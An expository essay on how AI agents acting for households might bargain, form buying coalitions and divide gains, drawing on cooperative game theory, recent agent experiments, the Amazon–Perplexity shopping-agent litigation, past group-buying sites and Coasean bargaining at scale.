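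A payment to yield can also be harmful. Suppose that nobody has booked yet and the owner lets the agents bid. Ana's agent would drop out once the rent had risen by 30 credits, so Ben would pay the owner 30 extra. If Ben's agent instead pays Ana's agent 20 credits not to bid, the two agents form a small cartel in which Ana gains 20, Ben saves 10 and the owner loses 30.

### Evidence from experiments

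Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, measured how much of the possible gain traders achieve when they bargain freely. They used the same kind of chip-trading game as *Choose Your Agent*. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and players' private values for the other colours range from 10 cents to a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can trade it to the second for a green chip, and they gain 30 and 40 cents respectively.

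In the study, 216 people played in groups of three for real money. Groups of language models (either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game. They track what each colour might be worth to the other players and rule out values that do not fit those players' behaviour. For example, if a player refuses to give a red chip for a green one, the program infers that red is worth at least 50 cents to that player. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain from the trade multiplied by the probability that somebody will accept.

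The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o did about equally well, achieving between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved between 42% and 45%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

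GPT-4o often missed better deals later because it traded too readily. Qian and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with a player who swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, the player was offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have gained $2.00, but had only one red chip left.

The largest possible gain is what a planner who knew every player's values could achieve without leaving anyone worse off. Bayesian agents trading separately fall short of this maximum by 20% to 26%, so a coalition of them could add at most that much, even if its members shared everything they knew. In practice they would probably gain less, because each member would have a reason to misstate its values. Qian and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no form of decentralised bargaining over private values can guarantee both honesty and an efficient outcome.

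Each group contained only people, only language models or only Bayesian agents, which probably makes the language models and Bayesian agents look better than they would in a real market. The Bayesian agents assumed that other players would accept any trade that left them slightly better off. This is true of other Bayesian agents, but people may reject an offer they find unfair. GPT-4o's generosity did not reduce its group's total, because another copy received whatever it gave away. A principal would lose money if their agent made such gifts to a stranger's agent.

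Both language models date from May 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it could not reliably propose valid trades. That model had outperformed people in the games among agents that preceded *Choose Your Agent*, so the results may depend heavily on how researchers set up the agents. Users' prompts also add variation. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, results varied more when agents negotiated from people's prompts than when people negotiated for themselves.

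An agent has to find good offers before it can bargain over them, and this is harder in bigger markets. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of competing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search for businesses worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All of the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times more from replying quickly than from offering better quality. If real agents behave like this, businesses will compete to answer first, and prices will do little to direct customers to the best offer.

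### Whether a shop may turn an agent away

An agent can trade only in markets that allow it. Amazon has tried to keep agents out by suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a district court granted an injunction that would have temporarily barred the Assistant from the site, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the injunction.

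The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers return instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's.

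The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for the user. But the decision is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment, and covers only the federal law and its Californian counterpart. The judges said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or contacted a shop's servers directly. They also did not settle whether the Assistant is like an ordinary browser that fills in an address, as Perplexity argued, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

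MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents' access broke the conditions customers had accepted. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

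Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, think both sides have reasonable claims. Agents profit from data that platforms pay to collect and maintain, but a platform that blocks them may be trying to monopolise access to its customers. Bishop (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that the companies are also fighting over who will control the relationship with the customer.

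In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an agent may use a user's account. They define a delegation right as the user's right to have an agent do what the user may already do, with no extra privileges. The user remains the account holder and can withdraw permission at any time. Their economic model compares three rules: a platform veto, an unconditional right for users to use an agent, and legal protection only for agents certified for security, accountability and compliance with traffic limits.

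An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose an agent company must spend $60 to adapt its agent to a shop, and the agent would then create $100 of value. The agent would also cause $30 of harm to the shop and other people, which the company could prevent by spending another $10. If the shop has a veto, it can wait until the company has spent the $60 and then demand half of the $100 for access. The company foresees that it would receive $50 for a $60 investment, so it never builds the agent. If users have an unconditional right, the company builds the agent but has no reason to prevent harm to others, and the net gain is $100 − $60 − $30 = $10. If only certified agents have protection, the company also spends the $10 to prevent the harm, and the net gain rises to $100 − $60 − $10 = $30.

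The ranking depends on how much value the agent creates and how much harm it threatens. With less value and more harm, a veto could be the best rule. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging, where an agent that summarises its user's chats also reads friends' messages without their permission. In their simulations, certification did better than either extreme, but these results only illustrate the model and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute. Much would depend on who sets the standard, since a platform with enough influence could turn certification into an effective veto.

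Neither the ruling nor the proposed right clearly protects a coalition. The Ninth Circuit's ruling dealt with one person using a tool on their own machine and in their own account. If thirty households pooled their orders and a company's server placed them all at once, Amazon could argue that the company, not the households, was accessing its computers. The proposed delegation right covers only what an account holder may already do alone, so it would not help the households if the shop limited how many batteries one account could order.

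## Which coalitions hold together and how they divide the gains

Households that are free to place a joint order still have to agree on who gets how much of the saving, and each will compare its share with what it could get elsewhere. Game theorists model this as a coalitional game, which consists of a set *N* of players and a number *v*(*S*) for every group *S* they could form. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines *v*(*S*) as the amount the group can be sure of winning whatever everybody else does. One number per group is enough only if members can pay each other in money. Outsiders must also lose little by carrying out threats against the group, because otherwise *v*(*S*) would take into account attacks that nobody would really make.

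Suppose households A, B and C have already chosen their batteries, and that a joint order saves money only on delivery. A household that orders alone saves nothing, so *v*(A) = *v*(B) = *v*(C) = 0. Whether the three stay together depends on what each pair could save without the third.

### When a pair would rather leave

Let *x*ᵢ be the amount that member *i* receives. A division is in the core if

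Σ *x*ᵢ over all members of *N* = *v*(*N*), and

Σ *x*ᵢ over the members of *S* ≥ *v*(*S*) for every group *S*.

In words, the members share out everything they gain together, and every subgroup receives at least as much as it could get alone.

Suppose the installer's van holds two batteries. Any two households save $60 by ordering together, and all three save $72, because the third battery needs another trip. To keep every pair from leaving, the division must satisfy

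*x*_A + *x*_B ≥ 60, *x*_A + *x*_C ≥ 60 and *x*_B + *x*_C ≥ 60.

Adding these up counts each household's share twice, so 2(*x*_A + *x*_B + *x*_C) ≥ 180 and the three would need at least $90. They have only $72, so the core is empty.

The agents could keep switching partners without ever settling. If the three start with $24 each, A and B can leave and take $30 each. C, left with nothing, offers A $35 to switch and keeps $25. B then offers C $30, which leaves A with nothing and a strong reason to make the next offer. Human negotiators would tire of this, but agents could continue until the installer's quote expired. Economists use such cases as an objection to Coase's argument about bargaining with low transaction costs.

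The three households save more together than any pair does, so a group of three is worthwhile even though it is unstable. If the group saved another $18, the total would be $90, and the only stable division would be $30 each. A $6 fee for each household that leaves would also make the group stable, if the group could enforce it, because a departing pair would then keep only $48, the same amount its members get by staying.

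Now suppose a bigger van carries all three batteries, and the total saving rises to $120 while a pair still saves $60. If each agent gets $40, every pair receives $80 and has no reason to leave. But $60 for A, $60 for B and nothing for C is also in the core, because C has no better offer. So is any other division in which nobody gets less than zero or more than $60. The core only rules out divisions that some subgroup could improve on, which often leaves a wide range for the agents to negotiate.

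### Paying members for what they add

The Shapley value picks a single division. Imagine that the members join in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total. Member *i*'s Shapley value is its average addition:

*φ*ᵢ = E[*v*(*P*ᵢ ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*ᵢ)],

where *P*ᵢ is the set of members who arrived before *i* and E is the average over all orders. Shapley had earlier proved that only this rule shares out the whole gain, treats interchangeable members alike and is additive, which means that a member's share of two separate games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

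Suppose only A has a drive where the van can unload. A saves $60 with either neighbour, B and C save nothing without A, and all three together save $90.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

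A therefore receives $50 and the others $20 each. This division is in the core because A and either neighbour together receive $70 and could save only $60 on their own. Equal shares of $30 would also be in the core, but only just, because A and B would then receive exactly what they could save without C.

The example has the same structure as Shapley's model of a landlord and peasants, in which the landlord owns the only field and the harvest depends on the number of labourers. The landlord receives the average of the harvests for every number of labourers from zero to the full workforce. For A, this is the average of 0, 60 and 90, which is 50. The owner of something essential gets a large share but not everything, because the field produces nothing without labourers.

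Shapley values are not always stable. In another of Shapley's examples, some people own one left glove each and others own one right glove each. A matched pair is worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value gives the left glove's owner about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. The left glove's owner and either of the others receive about 83 cents between them, but they could leave and earn a dollar together. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the left glove's owner.

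The core can be very sensitive to small imbalances. With five left gloves and six right ones, it gives the owners of right gloves nothing, while the Shapley value gives them 31.5 cents each. Shapley explains that these owners might still have some bargaining power. If two of them withdrew from the market, one pair fewer would be made, but right gloves would become scarcer than left ones, and the threat of withdrawing could raise the price of right gloves. Shapley compares this to sellers colluding to support a price. A share that reflects bargaining power may therefore reward a member for its ability to do harm.

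The conflict between the two rules can disappear in very large groups. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, studied games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually. They proved that the core contains only the Shapley value under certain assumptions, which include that groups never lose by merging and that doubling the number of every kind of member doubles the gain. A street of thirty households is far from this limit, particularly if one of them owns the only usable drive.

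### Which rule suits independent agents

Agents whose principals can leave should check the core first, because a division outside it gives some of them a reason to leave. If the core contains many divisions and the Shapley value is one of them, it is a reasonable choice. In the example with A's drive, the agents could justify a split of $50, $20 and $20 as a reward for contribution, and no subgroup could do better by leaving.

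The Shapley value can take priority over the core when members cannot leave or do not want to. For example, a company that runs several agents may want to know which of them contributed most to a result, and none of them can take its share to a competitor. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly matches the Shapley value to the problem of assigning credit among learning agents, and the core to the stability of the resulting credit scheme. The households could also use Shapley values that lie outside the core if they have signed a binding contract.

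Both rules require estimates that agents may have reason to distort. To calculate A's share, the group must know what B and C could save without A, and B's agent gains if the others believe B has an excellent alternative. A principal may also be able to increase its share by posing as several members. The number of estimates also grows quickly, since three households can form seven groups and thirty can form more than a billion. Agents can approximate the Shapley value by averaging over a random sample of joining orders, but they still need a reliable estimate for each group that comes up in the sample.

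### When members care who else is in the group

Sometimes a group cannot adjust its members' shares. It may have agreed in advance to split everything equally, or its members may care mainly about who else is in the group, as neighbours sharing a ten-year contract might. Game theorists call this a hedonic game, in which each player ranks the groups it could belong to by their members alone. The outcome is a division *π* of all players into separate groups.

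Such a division is Nash-stable if no single player would rather move to another group or be alone. In symbols, for every player *i* in a group *C*, and for every *C′* that is either another group in *π* or the empty group,

*C* ≽ᵢ *C′* ∪ {*i*},

where ≽ᵢ means that *i* likes the group on the left at least as much as the one on the right.

In the example with the small van, an equal-split rule would give each household $30 in a pair, $24 in a group of three and nothing alone. The group of three is Nash-stable, because a household that left on its own would lose $24. But A and B could leave together and get $30 each. Nash stability covers only one departure at a time, so it is a weak guarantee when agents can privately plan to leave together.

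Nash stability is too strict in another way. If A and B form a pair and C stays alone, the division is not Nash-stable because C would like to join, even though A and B would refuse, since C's arrival would cut their shares from $30 to $24. Under a weaker requirement, individual stability, an agent's wish to move makes a division unstable only if nobody in the receiving group would lose by the move. This fits independent agents better, because a coalition can usually turn an applicant away.

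With equal splits, C also can't break up the pair, because it can offer B only the $30 B already has. A ban on side payments would therefore end the bidding that made every division unstable, but the street would save $60 instead of $72.

In some hedonic games, however the agents are grouped, some of them would rather leave and form a different group. Suppose A would most like to share a contract with B, B with C, and C with A, and all of them prefer any pair to being alone or in a group of three. If A and B pair up, B would rather join C, and C would accept. C would then rather join A, and A would rather go back to B. A more persuasive agent cannot make any grouping stable, because the preferences form a cycle.

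### Why the best grouping is hard to find

Thirty households may save more by forming several groups than by forming one. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues point out in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998) that larger groups need more communication, have harder planning problems and may face antitrust penalties. Without these drawbacks, merging two groups would never hurt, because the merged group could carry on as its parts did. Because merging can reduce the total gain, a coordinator has to search for the division into groups that makes it largest.

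Three households can be grouped into coalitions in only five ways, but ten can be grouped in 115,975 ways and fifteen in almost 1.4 billion. Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for checking every grouping at about 15 agents. Faster computers raise that limit only slowly, since adding a sixteenth household multiplies the number of groupings by more than seven.

If no group has a negative value, a coordinator can search only some of the divisions and still guarantee a minimum share of the largest possible gain. For example, ten households can form one or two groups in 512 ways, and every possible group appears in at least one of these divisions. The best division overall contains at most ten groups, none worth more than the best group found in the 512, so the best of the 512 must achieve at least a tenth of the largest possible gain. Checking one more division, in which every household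 is alone, raises the guarantee to a fifth.

Sandholm and colleagues proved that if the groups' values follow no known pattern, a method must check at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions of *n* agents to guarantee any fraction of the maximum total value. For thirty households, that is about 537 million divisions. Even after that many checks, the best division could still be 12 times as good as the one found, according to *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014), which presents a later method.

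Real buying groups are often easier to arrange than this worst case. If thirty households all want the same battery and live equally close together, only the sizes of the groups matter, and there are 5,604 combinations of sizes. If no van can serve more than three households, the coordinator needs the values of only 4,525 groups instead of a billion. The search becomes harder when every household has its own preferences about dates, brands and neighbours, which is also when a personal agent would be most useful.

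Agents that share the work of searching for the best division into coalitions may hide a good one if it gives their principals a smaller share of the gains. Sandholm and colleagues propose random checks. One agent searches another's part again, and if it finds a better division than the other reported, it collects a fine from that agent. If everyone always searched honestly, no check would earn a fine and agents would have no reason to check, so in equilibrium they both cheat and check some of the time. A larger fine makes honest searching more likely. The scheme requires that agents can pay the fine and can be made to pay it.

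### From software agents to buying clubs

Researchers were studying coalitions of software agents long before language models. *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995), a paper from a 1993 workshop, assumes that a coalition forms if and only if every member gains by joining. *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) presents a method for cooperating agents to divide tasks among groups without a central planner. The method limits the size of groups to keep the search manageable. Sandholm and colleagues note that it guarantees only a result within a loose bound of the best possible under that limit, and that the limit itself may exclude far better groups.

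A fuller version, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998), covers tasks that no single agent can perform and tasks that a group performs more efficiently. It won an award for influential papers in 2014 (Bar-Ilan University, *IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award, 2014*, 2014). This work fits delivery robots owned by one firm well, because they can accept any assignment that helps the firm. Agents for three households can't accept every plan that saves the street money, because some plans may leave one household worse off. In 1998, Sandholm and colleagues described a situation closer to the households', in which each company or person hoping to cut costs by coordinating had its own negotiating agent.

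Tsvetovat and Sycara (2000) built a test system in which customers' agents formed "buying clubs" to get volume discounts. *Mechanisms for Coalition Formation and Cost Sharing in an Electronic Marketplace* looked for ways to divide the cost that would both keep subgroups from leaving and encourage buyers to be honest about what they would pay. In its tests, the two properties tended to go together. *Performance of Software Agents in Non-Transferable Payoff Group Buying* considered buyers who cannot pay each other, and suggested that software could help because people find it hard to spot deals in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

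### Why group-buying sites faded

Meanwhile, companies tried group buying without personal agents. Mercata and MobShop listed products whose prices fell as more people ordered them. *The Economics of Group Purchasing* (Ellison, 2014) gives the example of a Sony DVD player that costs $100 each for up to five buyers, $95 for six to 25, and $90 for more than 25. Buyers had to commit at the current price but paid less if the group grew enough to lower it.

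MobShop's membership at first grew quickly, from 37,000 to 132,000 between January and April 2000 (Liu and Sutanto, 2012, *Buyers' purchasing time and herd behavior on deal-of-the-day group-buying websites*). But in January 2001, Mercata closed and MobShop ended its consumer service to concentrate on selling software (Liu, 2001, *MobShop Discontinues Consumer Service*).

Their timing was poor. E-Commerce Times reported that 210 internet companies had closed during 2000, 109 of them in e-commerce, so the two failures do not prove that group buying was a bad idea. But Liu and Sutanto also cite three problems with the sites that Kauffman and Wang identified in 2002: ordinary consumers found the system complicated, they had to wait for each sale to end, and too few of them bought to earn discounts that could compete with large retailers' prices.

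The waiting also made groups slow to start. *Incentive Mechanisms, Fairness and Participation in Group-Buying Auctions* explains that early buyers saw a high price and had a reason to hold back until others had brought it down. *New Buyers' Arrival under Dynamic Pricing Market Microstructure* (Kauffman and Wang, 2001) analysed orders on MobShop and found that existing orders attracted new ones. Orders also rose when the next price cut was near and in the last three hours of a sale. A group that had started to grow could therefore grow faster, but a small group might never reach that point.

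Ellison gives a deeper reason for the small discounts. In a study with Snyder of wholesale medicine prices, size helped buyers only if they could take their order elsewhere. Hospitals can choose to stock just one of two similar ulcer drugs, so the makers must compete for their business. Drugstores have to stock both, because customers arrive with prescriptions for a particular drug. As a result, large drugstore chains paid only very slightly less than small independent ones.

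Mercata gathered buyers for one particular model, so it could not threaten Sony with a switch to Samsung. In Ellison's example, 157 people who have already agreed to buy a Sony player have much less bargaining power than 157 people who want the best deal on any player with the same features. The value *v*(*S*) of a buying group therefore depends less on its size than on how many members would accept a substitute.

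A household's agent could help by asking which three batteries would be acceptable and telling the group. The old sites had no way to collect this information. The agent could also watch a sale for two weeks without bothering anyone. But if waiting takes no effort, agents may be even more inclined than people to let others order first. A wide choice of products also helps only if the agent's mandate allows it to accept the cheaper substitute when the offer arrives.

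Groupon, which started in Chicago in 2008, solved several of the old problems without agents. Liu and Sutanto write that it originally offered one deal a day at a known discount, which took effect only if enough people signed up. Buyers knew the final price in advance, and the short deadline encouraged them to act. Discounts ranged from about 50% to 95%, but sellers made hardly any profit on the sales and took part mainly for publicity. Ellison adds that Groupon later dropped the minimum number of buyers, and doubts how much the discounts ever owed to group bargaining. Such deals may suit a restaurant that wants to be better known, but an installer with a full order book has little reason to sell batteries at half price.

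### An experiment with language models

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language models form stable groups. Six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, had to form groups to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to switch, and one agent could then move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

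When agents were asked only which group they preferred, 41.8% of episodes ended in a division that the researchers classed as Nash-stable, compared with 28.3% under random grouping. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and prompting them to compare members' skills, expected results and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. With the most detailed prompt, agents also gave more consistent answers when asked the same question again. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

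These percentages do not show that the agents chose groups that were good for them. To define a group's value, Guo and colleagues take the best score that any member has in each skill, average these scores and subtract a coordination cost:

*v*(*S*) = average of the best scores − 0.15 × |*S*|^1.3,

where |*S*| is the number of members, who share the value equally. They illustrate the formula with three agents, whose scores in the three skills are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). They compare a pair with the group of three and conclude that the larger group suffers from its coordination costs. But they do not report what each agent would get alone, which the same formula also gives.

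| Group | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Value | Share per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

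Each agent gets about three times as much alone as in its best pair. A pair would need almost perfect scores in all three skills for its members to do as well as they do alone.

The six agents in the experiment have the same problem. By the formula, each would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and even less in a larger group. The only Nash-stable division therefore leaves every agent alone, at every level of coordination cost that Guo and colleagues tried. Yet the average group in their main experiment had 2.1 members. They judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% measures how often the agents said they were content to stay, whether or not they would have gained by leaving.

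The formula may leave out good reasons the agents had for preferring groups. Answers were 81% accurate with the most detailed prompt and 72% accurate with the simplest, and groups that mixed different models did better than groups built on one. If accuracy was what mattered, the formula may have penalized working together far too heavily. In that case, the experiment is evidence that structured prompts help agents settle into useful teams, but the claim about Nash stability still lacks support.

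The models also date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues call for tests on newer ones. They expect more consistent models to form stable groups more often. That is plausible, but using more consistent models would not correct the measure of stability.

A bigger limitation for coalitions that act for people is that these agents differed in skill but not in whom they served. None had a principal who would lose money in a bad group, and none could bargain over its share or refuse a new member. The paper's example of an unstable game depends on these rules. A strong agent would get 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, but together they would get 0.32 each, so the weak agent keeps joining the strong one, which keeps leaving. If the strong agent could refuse, both would stay alone. No payment between them could make a partnership worthwhile, because they produce 1.10 in total apart and only 0.63 together.

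The three battery orders would make a better test. Each agent would serve a different household, know only that household's savings, and be free to propose shares, reject partners and leave. Researchers could work out the answers beforehand and compare the agents' choices with them. With the small van, a group of three should keep breaking up unless something binds it, and with the larger van the agents should be able to settle on $40 each.

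## Can cheap bargaining organise large groups of people?

Three neighbours can arrange a joint order themselves, so agents only save them some trouble. Agents would matter more if they could organise a whole town, where thousands of people have never met and each has a little at stake. The argument that they could do this builds on the Coase theorem, a result about bargaining.

### Coase's theorem

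Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, discussed the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists had concluded that the owner should be liable for the damage. According to the theorem that later economists drew from Coase's work, if the law is clear about who has which rights and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected will agree on whatever brings the largest total gain. The law then determines only how they share it.

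The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, illustrates this with a farmer whose fields lie beside a railway. One planted field earns the farmer $150 and two earn $160. One train a day earns the railway $100 and two earn $150, but each train does $60 of damage to each planted field. The best combination is one field and one train, which brings the two sides $190 in total. They can reach it under either rule:

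| Rule | Without a deal | Possible deal | Farmer ends with | Railway ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway need not pay for damage | One field, two trains | Farmer pays $51 to stop the second train | $39 | $151 |
| Railway must pay for damage | Two fields, no trains | Railway pays $11 to keep the second field empty | $161 | $29 |

The farmer and the railway know each other, and each can work out what the other stands to lose. But a factory may have thousands of neighbours.

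### Krier's argument

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could bring everyday life much closer to Coase's ideal, in which people settle conflicts by bargaining. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that high transaction costs keep the many people affected by noise, traffic and smoke from striking deals, so governments step in with general rules. But no planner knows what each household would put up with, so a ban treats a trivial nuisance and an intolerable one alike.

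According to Krier, agents would remove most of the cost of bargaining. Each would know its principal well and could negotiate with millions of others. If a child on the street has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel lorries a high price to enter, and a lorry's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a woman in labour needed to use the street to reach hospital, the neighbours' agents would charge her nothing. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

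Krier accepts that some problems would remain even if negotiation were free, such as a neighbour who demands an absurd sum, and he proposes new rules to address them. If the agents and the rules both work, 10,000 residents who hear that a factory plans to pollute more could immediately form a coalition and name one price for accepting the extra pollution.

The claim about bargaining costs is a forecast. Krier called near-free negotiation "a big assumption" in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin (*Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*). He could see agents arranging people's calendars within a couple of years, but he expected noise disputes to take longer because councils and residents would have to adopt the system. Obadia (2026) goes further, writing in a programme document for the UK research agency ARIA that AI is already collapsing bargaining costs.

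Suppose negotiation does come to take almost no time or money. In Krier's example, residents name a price for accepting pollution, which implies that the factory needs their consent. Any resident can then hold out for more. If the factory were free to pollute, the residents would have to pay it to stop, and each could leave the others to pay. Easier negotiation removes neither temptation, so much depends on Krier's new rules.

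### A bargaining club for three plots of land

Krier's main remedy for holdouts is a "bargaining club". Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier claims that nobody gains by overstating their price, because doing so might make the deal fail, and everyone receives the same price if it succeeds.

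The developer needs the land of all three households. Suppose that A would sell for 10, B for 20 and C for 30, in units of $10,000, and that the land is worth 100 to the developer. A sale would create a gain of 100 − 60 = 40. If all three are paid the same price, it must be at least 30, or C will refuse. At 30 each, the developer pays 90 and the sale goes ahead.

If A enters 15 instead of 10, nothing changes, as Krier predicts. But C's figure sets the price. If C enters 33 instead of its minimum of 30, the developer pays 99 and still buys, and C gains 3. If C enters 34, the total is 102 and everybody loses the sale.

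C will not know exactly where that limit lies. Suppose that C's agent knows it has the highest minimum and thinks the developer's value is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 120. If C enters *p*, its expected gain is

(*p* − 30) × (120 − 3*p*) / 30,

where the second part is the chance that the developer accepts. The expected gain is largest at *p* = 35, and at that price the sale goes through only half the time. A loyal and competent agent would therefore put at risk a sale that is always worth making.

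Economists know a payment rule that makes honesty the best choice for every owner. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, pays each owner the highest figure it could have entered before the sale stopped being worthwhile. This is the developer's value minus the other owners' minimums:

- A receives 100 − 20 − 30 = 50.
- B receives 100 − 10 − 30 = 60.
- C receives 100 − 10 − 20 = 70.

An owner gains nothing by padding its figure, because that figure does not affect its own payment. But the payments add up to 180 and the land is worth only 100 to the developer, so somebody else would have to contribute at least 80. If the rule must also keep the developer honest about what the land is worth to it, the developer pays only 60, the sum of the owners' minimums, and the shortfall grows to 120.

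The club could instead fix a price that no owner can influence, such as 32 each, and let everyone accept or refuse. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the sale would fail at a price of 28 because C would refuse, and at 35 because the developer would refuse. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, for one buyer and one seller, a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In larger groups, it is more likely that at least one person will refuse. If each of 50 owners independently has a 95% chance of accepting a price, all 50 will accept it only 8% of the time.

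Krier also suggests a fee on high claims. Owners would regularly pay a percentage of the price they name, so someone who puts $10 million on a house to block a development would pay tax on $10 million. If the rate were 2% a year, C's extra claim of $30,000 would cost $600 a year, which is a good reason not to inflate the price when no buyer is expected. The fee would do little to deter C once a developer has arrived and the $30,000 may be only weeks away. It would work better if owners had to declare their prices long in advance and stand by them. Even then, an owner who truly would not leave for less than $1 million would pay $20,000 a year to stay at home. Krier says that clubs can be voluntary, but few such owners would join a club that charged this fee.

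Another of his safeguards would require a coalition that blocks a project to compensate everyone who loses as a result, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents if the project had gone ahead. This may well be fair, but it changes the rights that the bargaining was supposed to start from, because an owner who must pay for refusing to sell no longer has a full right to refuse.

### Private information

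A cleverer club would not solve the problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer who each know only their own value for an object. If the ranges of possible values overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following without outside money:

- make honesty each side's best choice when the other is honest,
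- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and
- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more.

The proof covers every possible bargaining procedure. For any way of haggling, one can imagine a broker who asks both sides how much they value the item and then makes the moves they would have made themselves. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, its original moves would not have been its best ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to examine only procedures in which people report their values honestly.

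They apply the result to a case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say $0 to $100. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller with value *s* does best to ask for 2*s*/3 + 25, and a buyer with value *b* does best to offer 2*b*/3 + 8.33. A seller who values the object at $40 therefore asks for $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them $20 between them.

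In this case no other procedure has a higher expected gain. It misses 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves 84% of the possible gain. Securing the rest would take an average subsidy of $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the entire expected gain from making every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds that full efficiency is possible under different assumptions about how people value money and goods. Private information therefore reduces the gains from trade between two parties but seldom eliminates them.

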